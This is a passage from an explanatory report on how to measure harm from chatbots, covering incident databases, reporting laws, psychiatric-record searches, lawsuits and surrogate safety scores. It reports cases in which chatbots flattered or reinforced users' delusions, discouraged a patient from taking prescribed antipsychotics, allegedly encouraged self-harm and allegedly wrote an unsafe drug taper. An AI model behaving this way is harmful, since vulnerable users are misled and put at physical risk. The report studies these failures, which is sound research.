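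In this dataset, "harm" means harm to the organization that deployed the chatbot. The main harm was damage to reputation in almost 90% of incidents and financial loss in two incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues rated severity partly by press coverage, so a bad reply that made international news could rank above one that injured a user but got no publicity. Organizations shut the chatbot down after about 12% of the incidents and made no change to how it operated after 69%.

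They ran ten moderation systems on the conversations to see how many failures each would have flagged. They also gave three general language models the dataset's hazard categories and asked them to flag failures. The table shows results for six of the ten systems and all three language models.

| System | Unsafe conversations flagged, of 68 | Safe versions flagged by mistake, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
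| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

Of the ten moderation systems, LLM Guard flagged the most failures (76%), but it also flagged 51% of the safe versions of the conversations. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 40% because it divides false alarms by all flags instead of by all safe versions.

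Many of the failures were false statements, which a filter for abusive language can't detect. In one conversation, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. A moderation system would need information about who she was to flag the claim as false.

The general language models did better partly because they were given the list of hazards Le Jeune and colleagues had drawn up from these incidents, whereas most moderation systems are built to detect their own categories. GPT-4o had also drafted the safe versions, which may have made them easier for it to recognize. The test can identify which published failures a tool could have flagged, but not how many injuries it would have prevented, because it leaves out conversations that never became public and a company may ignore a flag or act on it too late.

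### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could reveal cases that never reach the press. As of October 2026, few reporting requirements apply to language models, and those that do cover only the most serious events or the largest developers.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, and certain security breaches, losses of control and deception by a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, apart from an anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
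| California SB 243, reporting from July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | The number of times they referred users to crisis services, and their procedures for suicidal thoughts | Once a year | Yes, the state posts the data online |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar events to SB 53 | 72 hours | The law doesn't require it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk, since August 2025 | Developers of the models | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to health | Without undue delay | The law doesn't require it |
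| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Providers, and in some cases the organizations using the system | Serious incidents | 15 days at most, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The law doesn't require it |

The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In practice this also postpones the incident reports, because companies can't report on high-risk systems until the rules for such systems apply.

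SB 53 counts a harm as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. One user's suicide after conversations with a chatbot would normally fall below that threshold. In the EU, a single death can count as a serious incident if the model directly or indirectly led to it, but someone has to establish that link. The Portuguese woman's loss of her flat would probably not have to be reported under any of these laws.

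A deadline that starts at discovery also does not shorten the time before discovery. In the Medicare case, OpenAI discovered the event in August, so such a rule could not have led to a report before then. OpenAI notified the government 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August it made the discovery. A 72-hour limit would have shortened that delay.

SB 243 will produce the only public figures on individual chatbots, but they will count how often a chatbot referred users to crisis services, not what happened to those users. If a company reports 40,000 referrals one year and 80,000 the next, the increase may mean that more of its users are suicidal, that it has more users, or that its chatbot has become better at recognizing the signs.

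### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The AIID held 657 incidents in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), and its numbering had passed 1,600 by the end of July 2026. That growth alone can't show whether AI became more dangerous, because a count of reports combines three things:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

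Suppose in one year chatbot use triples, the harm per use halves, and journalists become twice as likely to report each case. The number of reports then triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), although each conversation has become safer. The same problem affects comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of companies' disclosures to investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. But OpenAI also has hundreds of millions of users and constant press attention, both of which can raise its count even if its products do no more harm per use.

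Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from harm for American users who discuss suicide or self-harm with chatbots. They estimated the number of weekly users and assumed that 0.15% had such conversations, the share OpenAI had published for ChatGPT. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
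| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, the number of bad responses rose by two thirds while their rate fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" but give it only a 59% probability after roughly accounting for uncertainty.

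The percentages are less reliable than the method. OpenAI's results came from conversations chosen for their difficulty, so 60% is probably far too high for ordinary traffic. The calculation also applies one company's 2025 figures to every chatbot and to 2024. The table counts bad replies, which are potential rather than realized harm.

Incident databases contain far fewer cases. For the same question, Mengesha and colleagues found two individual cases in the AIID for 2024 and six for 2025, and one and three in the OECD's monitor. Both counts tripled, as did the estimated number of conversations, so the rate per conversation may not have changed. But the counts are so small that chance could explain much of the increase, and newspapers may also have become more interested in such cases.

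California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. These reports are a rare chance to check press-based data against an official record, and no such record exists for harm from chatbots. Abraham and colleagues compared the reports with the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, so months with many collisions were hardly more likely to have many AIID entries. Some of the difference is reasonable, since newspapers have little reason to cover minor collisions, but the AIID can't be used to track even the trend in collisions.

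The OECD has tried a different denominator, the number of AI-related events in the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk on the OECD's monitor, reports that the number of incidents is rising but remains stable relative to all such events. This corrects for growing interest in AI, but the denominator doesn't measure how much AI is used. If a million more people started using chatbots and the newspapers didn't write about it, the denominator wouldn't change.

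### Disproportionality ratios

Researchers who study chatbot incident reports often don't know how many people used each chatbot or how many incidents went unreported. Drug regulators have the same problem with the reports of side effects they receive from doctors and patients. They therefore compare the mix of side effects reported for one drug with the mix reported for others, a method called disproportionality analysis. Researchers could apply this method to chatbots.

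In this invented example, a database has 200 reports about a companion app and 1,800 about other chatbots.

| | Reports of self-harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Other chatbots | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |

Self-harm makes up 15% of the reports about the companion app and 5% of the reports about the other apps, so the proportional reporting ratio is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3. Under a common rule in drug safety, a ratio of at least 2 is a signal to investigate if it is based on at least three cases and the statistical difference is large enough.

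Calculating the ratio doesn't require knowing the number of users. If the app had twice as many users, reports of self-harm and of other problems would both roughly double, and the ratio would stay at 3. It would also stay the same if the app's users were half as likely as others to report problems of any kind.

The ratio can be 3 even if the app does not triple the risk of self-harm. Journalists may look for self-harm cases among its users because of an earlier scandal, or people already at risk may be more likely to choose it. Unrelated complaints can also lower the ratio and hide a danger. If a billing error produced 200 extra complaints about the app, self-harm would fall to 30 of 400 reports, or 7.5%, and the ratio would drop to 1.5. That would be too low to trigger a signal, even though just as many people had been harmed.

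AIID editors record the systems involved, and MIT's tracker adds types of harm, so researchers could already calculate such ratios. They would have to remove entries that came from a targeted search, because a project like Atherton's work on Kosovo would otherwise create a signal just by adding entries.

### Capture–recapture

Researchers can estimate the total number of incidents by comparing lists of them, using a method that ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 30% of all the fish. Epidemiologists use the same method with two lists of patients.

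Suppose one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 24 appear on both. The first list contains 24 of the second list's 80 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is

N = 120 × 80 / 24 = 400

The two lists together contain 176 different incidents (120 + 80 − 24), so about 224 of the estimated 400 are missing from both. Because only 24 incidents appear on both lists, the estimated total is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 280 to 520.

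This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. The AIID and the OECD's monitor violate this assumption because both depend mainly on news reports. Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred but newspapers covered only 400. If one list included 30% of the covered incidents and the other independently included 20%, they would contain 120 and 80 incidents and share 24. The formula would again give 400, the number of incidents in the news, and miss the other 600.

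Missed matches between the lists push the estimate up instead. The Portuguese woman's case might appear on one list under the date of the chatbot's answer and on the other under the date she lost her flat. If researchers missed six of the 24 shared incidents, they would count 18 and estimate a total of 533. Duplicate entries within a list also distort the result, so researchers would first need to remove them from the OECD's data.

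A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as patient files. Both lists would also have to use the same definition of harm and cover the same period and country. If one list included near misses and the other only injuries, the overlap would be too small and the estimated total too high.

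## Medical, court and crime records

Hospitals, courts and police forces open files after something has gone wrong. Researchers who use these files start from the harm and look back for a chatbot's part in it, unlike in an experiment, where they observe what happens after people use one. The files usually describe the harm well but often contain little about the chatbot, because the people who wrote them had no particular reason to ask about it.

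### A search through ten million notes

Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes a study of this kind by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard in Denmark. They searched more than ten million notes in the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients, who were treated between September 2022 and June 2025 in a region with about 1.4 million residents. Their search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings such as "ChatGBT", which they collected by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name.

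The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients.

Worsening delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases. In six cases, a chatbot appeared to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked one about methods of self-injury. Five patients with eating disorders had used chatbots to fixate on calories. Others became more manic or used a chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. Not all of these cases clearly show realized harm, because a patient who asks about self-injury is in danger, but the question alone doesn't show that the chatbot's answer made anything worse.

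The notes also describe 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and another 20 who used them for practical tasks.

The researchers emphasise in Aarhus University's *New research* that the study does not document direct causation. A man who believes he is a prophet will probably talk about it to anyone available, including a chatbot. His psychiatrist may then record both the belief and the chatbot use, although the belief might have grown just as strong without the conversations.

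### Why 38 in 54,000 is not a risk

Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%. That would be the risk from chatbots only if all 54,000 patients had used one, the notes included every harmful case, and chatbots had caused the harm in all 38. Clinicians in the region don't routinely ask about chatbots, so nobody knows how many patients used them. The search terms would also miss a note that named only another product, such as Gemini. The table shows how much the estimated risk changes under invented assumptions.

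| Patients who used a chatbot | Share of harmful cases in the notes | Share of the 38 cases that the chatbot caused | Risk per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54,000 | All | All | 0.07% |
| 30,000 | All | Half | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | One in ten | All | 3.8% |

Dividing instead by the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot gives 30%, which is probably far too high, because clinicians have more reason to mention a chatbot when it seems to be part of the problem.

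The number of notes describing potential harm rose over the period. Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. He also believes there are many more cases than the 38 found. He may be right, but some of those 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

### Psychosis records in Tennessee

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. From the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care, they picked out patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. After removing incidental matches, they had 73 patients and sorted them into three groups:

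| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that made psychosis worse | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness, but the way clinicians write notes could also produce this pattern. A psychiatrist who meets a patient in a first episode looks for a trigger, while someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years has many routine notes that can mention harmless chatbot use, such as asking for a recipe. Even among the 28, the raters classified only three as previously healthy people in whom the chatbot had set off new symptoms. They classified 18 as people whose existing symptoms the chatbot had worsened.

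Of the 28 harmful interactions, 24 appear in notes written after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for sycophancy. But that period makes up more than half of the study, and both chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of it were growing.

The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care. Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges" with OpenAI's weekly estimates for psychosis and mania, 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, but OpenAI counted signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT had caused harm. The Danish figure for delusions, 11 patients or 0.02%, is a fairer comparison. The two hospital figures are close, but both depend on what clinicians happened to write down and could be far too low.

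### Case reports with a transcript

Doctors sometimes publish a detailed account of one patient, and a few have obtained the patient's conversations with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been perfected, and he spent much of that week talking to ChatGPT.

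The transcript shows that ChatGPT advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. It also told him "you're not crazy", played down the possibility that he was manic, and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him. Doctors then detained him in a psychiatric ward.

Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. ChatGPT's link to his refusal of treatment is stronger, since the transcript contains its advice and he cited it. But weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots, he again stopped taking olanzapine against medical advice, so he might have refused it the first time even without ChatGPT.

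Without the chat log, doctors have to guess what role the chatbot played. In another case, a man developed bromide poisoning after reportedly following a chatbot's suggestion. According to Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health*, his doctors couldn't see his log, so they asked ChatGPT a similar question themselves. The answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. This shows that ChatGPT could give such an answer, but doesn't confirm what it told him.

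A chat log can also help establish whether conversations began before an illness. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. The log began three months before she reached hospital. Her confusion and bizarre behaviour had lasted a week by then, so the conversations started before the recognized illness. But she also had a fever and hadn't slept, so doctors had to investigate physical causes as well.

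Collecting more cases doesn't show whether AI use caused the harm. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) analysed 35 reported cases in which psychotic symptoms began or got worse around the time of AI use. All 35 were selected because they involved both AI use and psychosis, so they can't show whether psychosis is more common among people who use AI.

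### Court files

Lawsuits can reveal whole conversations. In a suit over a death, the death itself is undisputed, but the family's claims about its cause are allegations until a court rules on them. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits by December 2026.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it. OpenAI (2025) also objects that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats. The company gave the full transcripts to the court under seal,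 so the public can read only what each side chose to quote.

OpenAI's two points don't settle what caused his death. A hundred messages that recommend help don't show that he was any safer. His earlier suicidal thoughts suggest that he would have been at risk without ChatGPT, but they may also have made him easier to harm.

Many cases end before a court rules on what caused the harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI had failed to offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts to its chatbots. The companies settled her suit in January 2026, so it produced no finding about whether the chatbot contributed to his death. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that they also agreed to settle suits by families in several other states.

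Quoted conversations can mislead if nobody knows who typed the user's messages. In a suit against Character.AI, Kentucky's attorney general quotes a chatbot's suggestion to "starve yourself for a week or two". He alleges that at least some of the users were children. But The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that it is unclear how the quoted chats were produced. If investigators posed as users, the chats only test the chatbot's output and don't record harm to anyone.

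Like incident databases, court files contain a biased sample. Lawyers have good reason to prefer cases with shocking transcripts, so the files probably overrepresent conversations in which the chatbot behaved unusually badly.

### From a conversation to a cause

To attribute an event to a model, investigators try to document every step from the request to the outcome. Evidence exists for each step in the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes the lawsuit her parents filed in October 2026.

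Wan asked ChatGPT about reducing lamotrigine, her anti-seizure drug, because she worried that it affected her speech in job interviews. Her parents allege that ChatGPT wrote a schedule for going from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days. She took her last dose around 10 February 2026 and died about two days later. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the complaint, a test found the drug in her body at about a fifth of the lowest usual therapeutic level. The schedule and the drug level suggest that she followed the advice, which a transcript alone couldn't show.

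The lack of medication may not have caused Wan's death, since some people with epilepsy die suddenly while taking theirs. It is also uncertain what she would have done without ChatGPT. She already wanted a lower dose, and might have stopped by herself or asked her neurologist, who told *The New York Times* that he would not have considered a reduction.

Police may also name a chatbot as a cause. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family says investigators identified long philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor in the boy's suicide. Even if the police reached that conclusion, they could not observe what would have happened if he had not used ChatGPT.

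Studies of large groups can narrow the estimate of how likely it is that a chatbot harmed a particular person, but they rarely settle an individual case. In the invented example from the start of this report, 500 chatbot users suffered a harm that 400 would have suffered without it. The chatbot harmed between 100 and 500 of them, so the chance that it harmed one picked at random is between 20% and 100%. In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. This range falls on both sides of 50%, so deciding the case would require evidence about the individual, such as Wan's schedule and blood test. If the chatbot had more than doubled the risk, even the lower end of the range would be above 50%.

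### Victims who never used the model

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Their estates are suing OpenAI separately, and both allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss his estate's suit because of hers. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in April 2026, partly because whether ChatGPT caused her death and whether it caused his suicide are not necessarily the same question. A study that counted only harmed users would not count Adams's death.

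In another suit, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence. In such a case, someone has to establish that a crime occurred before assessing the model's contribution to it.

Fraud has far more victims. The FBI's 2025 report on internet crime is the first to include AI, with 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the totals for all internet crime as 1,008,597 complaints and nearly $21 billion. AI-related cases therefore account for about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

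The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. Part of the difference may come from the type of scam, so it doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster can steal. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. That is about 70% of those losses, whereas investment scams made up about 40% of losses across all complaints.

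PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes the complaints behind the $893 million as containing references to AI. The total includes scams that used cloned voices and fake videos, which other kinds of AI can produce, so it is not an estimate of harm from language models. A victim may recognize a cloned voice afterwards but has little chance of knowing whether a model wrote an email, and the FBI says the figures may be too low. But many of these fraudsters would have stolen some of the money without AI.

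OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have closed for fraud, hacking and other misuse. Developers' logs contain evidence that victims lack, such as a fraudster's requests to the model, but usually not the victims' losses. Police who seize a fraudster's computer can match the messages that victims received with the model's outputs and trace the payments. To estimate how much the model added to the losses, they would also need to know how much the same fraudster was stealing before using it.

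### Case-control studies

In a case-control study, researchers choose people who have suffered a harm (the cases) and similar people from the same population who haven't (the controls). They then compare how many in each group had used a chatbot beforehand. Here is an invented example:

| | Heavy chatbot use | No heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| 400 people with a first psychotic episode | 40 | 360 |
| 1,600 controls | 80 | 1,520 |

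The odds of heavy use are 40/360 among the cases and 80/1,520 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.1. When the harm is rare, this is close to r1/r0, the ratio of the risk with heavy use to the risk without it. The hospital studies can't provide such a ratio because they have no comparable record of chatbot use among people who stayed well.

A trial would need 1.41 million people to detect a rise in yearly risk from 4 to 5 in 10,000. If half of the population used chatbots, a case-control study could detect the same 25% increase with about 1,260 cases and as many controls. A country of six million would have about 2,700 such cases a year.

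Comparisons between patients and healthy controls are subject to confounding, so researchers have to match or adjust for loneliness and any other factor that affects both chatbot use and illness. Patients looking for an explanation of their illness may also remember their chatbot use better than controls do. Researchers can avoid this bias by using downloaded chat logs from both groups.

Illness can also increase chatbot use. Someone who is becoming psychotic may stop sleeping and spend the nights using a chatbot, weeks before a diagnosis. Researchers would therefore need to measure use before the first symptoms, not just before the hospital admission. They could also compare each patient's use shortly before the symptoms with their use several months earlier. This controls for differences between people, such as a family history of psychosis, but not for the effect of a recent event such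 as a divorce.

### Linked records

Linking chatbot accounts to medical records would provide the missing denominator. A company could send identifiers and usage data for consenting users to a trusted agency, which would match the users with their hospital records and replace their names with codes. Researchers could then follow light and heavy users from the same date and count hospital admissions in each group. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, call for research that follows young people over time because the effect of chatbots on their suicide risk remains unknown.

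Linked records would still contain errors, for example when one person uses three companies' chatbots. Hospitals could improve the medical records by asking every psychiatric patient about AI use, as Bergson and colleagues recommend. They would then also record patients who use chatbots without problems.

### National trends

National statistics include people who would never join a study, but they don't separate chatbot users from everyone else. In a country with about 5,000 suicides a year, chance alone can move the count by about 140 in either direction, so a chatbot that caused or prevented 50 deaths a year would be impossible to detect in the total. Even a rise of 500 could come from unemployment, changes in mental health care or a new way of classifying deaths.

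A sudden change to one product is more useful to study than the rise of chatbots in general, which was gradual and happened while many other things changed. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. With linked records, researchers could compare hospital admissions before and after that date, both among people who had mostly used GPT-4o and among users of other models. If admissions fell only among the GPT-4o users, GPT-4o would be a likely cause of some of the earlier admissions. A rise would be harder to interpret, because losing a familiar chatbot can itself cause distress.

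## Whether output scores can stand in for measured outcomes

A developer can score a new model's outputs before releasing it, but a trial or a study of medical records can take months or years to show whether the model harmed anyone. If a better score reliably meant fewer harmed users, the developer could skip the slow study. Medical researchers face the same choice, because a drug trial that counts deaths needs many patients and long follow-up. They often measure something quicker instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this substitute for the outcome that matters to patients a surrogate endpoint.

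### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats. Fleming and DeMets write in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that people with this kind of irregular rhythm have almost four times the risk of dying from heart complications. Three drugs suppressed the extra beats, and US regulators approved them for patients with dangerous or severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths.

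The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its researchers randomized only patients whose extra heartbeats had already been suppressed by a drug, so the drugs were known to work on the surrogate in these patients. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) taking a placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991). DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020) that the drugs tripled the death rate, but the final figures give a ratio of about 2.4.

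### What a valid surrogate requires

DeMets and colleagues require that a surrogate be strongly correlated with the outcome, and that the treatment's effect on the surrogate capture its whole net effect on the outcome. The extra heartbeats met only the first requirement. The second, stricter requirement goes back to Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), which uses the word "surrogate" only for measurements that give a valid test of whether a treatment affects the true outcome.

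For a chatbot, the second requirement can be written as

P(harm | score, version) = P(harm | score)

For output scores to stand in for measured outcomes, knowing which version of the model produced a conversation should not change the estimated risk once an analyst knows the conversation's score. This condition fails in the following invented example. A new version of a model complies with the policy more often, partly because it answers every message about distress with a phone number, but some users feel dismissed and stop asking for help.

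| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that comply with the policy | 80% | 95% |
| Harms per 10,000 compliant conversations | 10 | 20 |
| Harms per 10,000 non-compliant conversations | 50 | 50 |
| Harms per 10,000 conversations overall | 18 | 21.5 |

An analyst with data only on the old version would expect the new one to cause 12 harms per 10,000 conversations (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 50). The actual rate rises to 21.5. But non-compliant conversations cause more harm than compliant ones in both versions, so an analyst studying either version alone would find the expected correlation between score and harm.

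Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can fail, and each could happen with a compliance score:

- The surrogate may not be among the causes of the outcome. If lonely people happen to prefer a chatbot that invents a childhood for itself, training it to stop improves the score and leaves them just as lonely.
- The treatment may affect only one of several causes. A chatbot that no longer disparages a user's friends can still keep him up until four in the morning.
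- The treatment may work in a way the surrogate doesn't register. A reminder to take a break could prevent harm without changing a single reply.
- The treatment may have side effects. Stricter refusals could drive people to a less careful product.

Fleming and DeMets consider side effects the most important of these. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Cholesterol was thus a misleading surrogate for the earlier treatments as a group, but it correctly indicated the direction of simvastatin's effect on deaths.

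DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate validated for one class of drugs may not work for another. Similarly, a compliance score that tracked harm when a developer changed a model's training on self-harm might not track it when the developer gave the model memory of past conversations. The score is also likely to become less informative once developers train models to raise it. Yu and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people target it.

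### Testing a score across many versions

Researchers can check a surrogate by collecting many randomized trials and testing whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. Cancer researchers did this for tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival. DeMets and colleagues report that across 24 trials of one class of cancer drugs, the effects on shrinkage and survival had a correlation of only 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89), even though patients whose tumours shrink live longer than other patients.

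That interval suggests that a developer could release two dozen model updates, each with some users kept on the old version and followed long enough to count harms, and still not know whether the score was a good guide.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to compare changes in a language model's safety score with changes in harm to its users. The closest work is *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which applies this comparison across trials to offline evaluation (tests without live users). Mental health researchers have been measuring outcomes less often. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review in which 50% of studies of older, rule-based chatbots tested clinical efficacy, compared with 16% of studies of chatbots built on language models.

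A developer would also have to decide which score to test. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that researchers rarely audit what safety scores measure. HELM Safety, a widely used test, averages five benchmarks, and readers commonly treat the average as a measure of how safe a model is. If one benchmark tracked harm and the other four did not, the average could improve while harm stayed the same. Testing each benchmark separately would avoid this problem.

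A model's score differs from the harm it causes partly because people make some kinds of request more often than others, which is easy to correct for. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate in each category by that category's share of real traffic. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 15.2% of sexual ones. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of conversations in the WildChat dataset and sexual ones 5.93%. The model would therefore give an unwanted self-harm reply in about one of every 90,000 queries and an unwanted sexual reply in about one of every 110. (The paper gives a lower figure for sexual content, apparently because it swapped the traffic shares of sexual and violent content.) These rates still don't measure harm, because a single self-harm reply may do more damage than hundreds of sexual ones.

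### Medical advice in the Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, is the closest experimental test of the gap between a model's answers and what people do with them. The researchers gave each of 1,298 British adults up to two of ten medical scenarios to treat as their own. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a terrible headache. Participants had to choose a course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

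The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later used GPT-4o to simulate the patient in 300 conversations.

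| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People in the control group chose the right course of action about as often as people with a model. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that somewhat under half of them named one. A developer who saw only the 94.9% would have expected the models to help.

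#### Where the information was lost

Some of the loss happened before the models gave their advice. In conversations with participants, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, 16 of which began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant whose scenario described gallstones left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain.

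Participants' final answers were worse still, with fewer than 34.5% of participants naming a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would probably have asked the first person how the headache had started.

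#### Why the cheaper tests missed it

Bean and colleagues matched 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, to the scenarios and compared the models' scores on them with participants' results. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Exam questions come with the relevant facts already selected, so they don't test whether a model can get those facts from a worried person.

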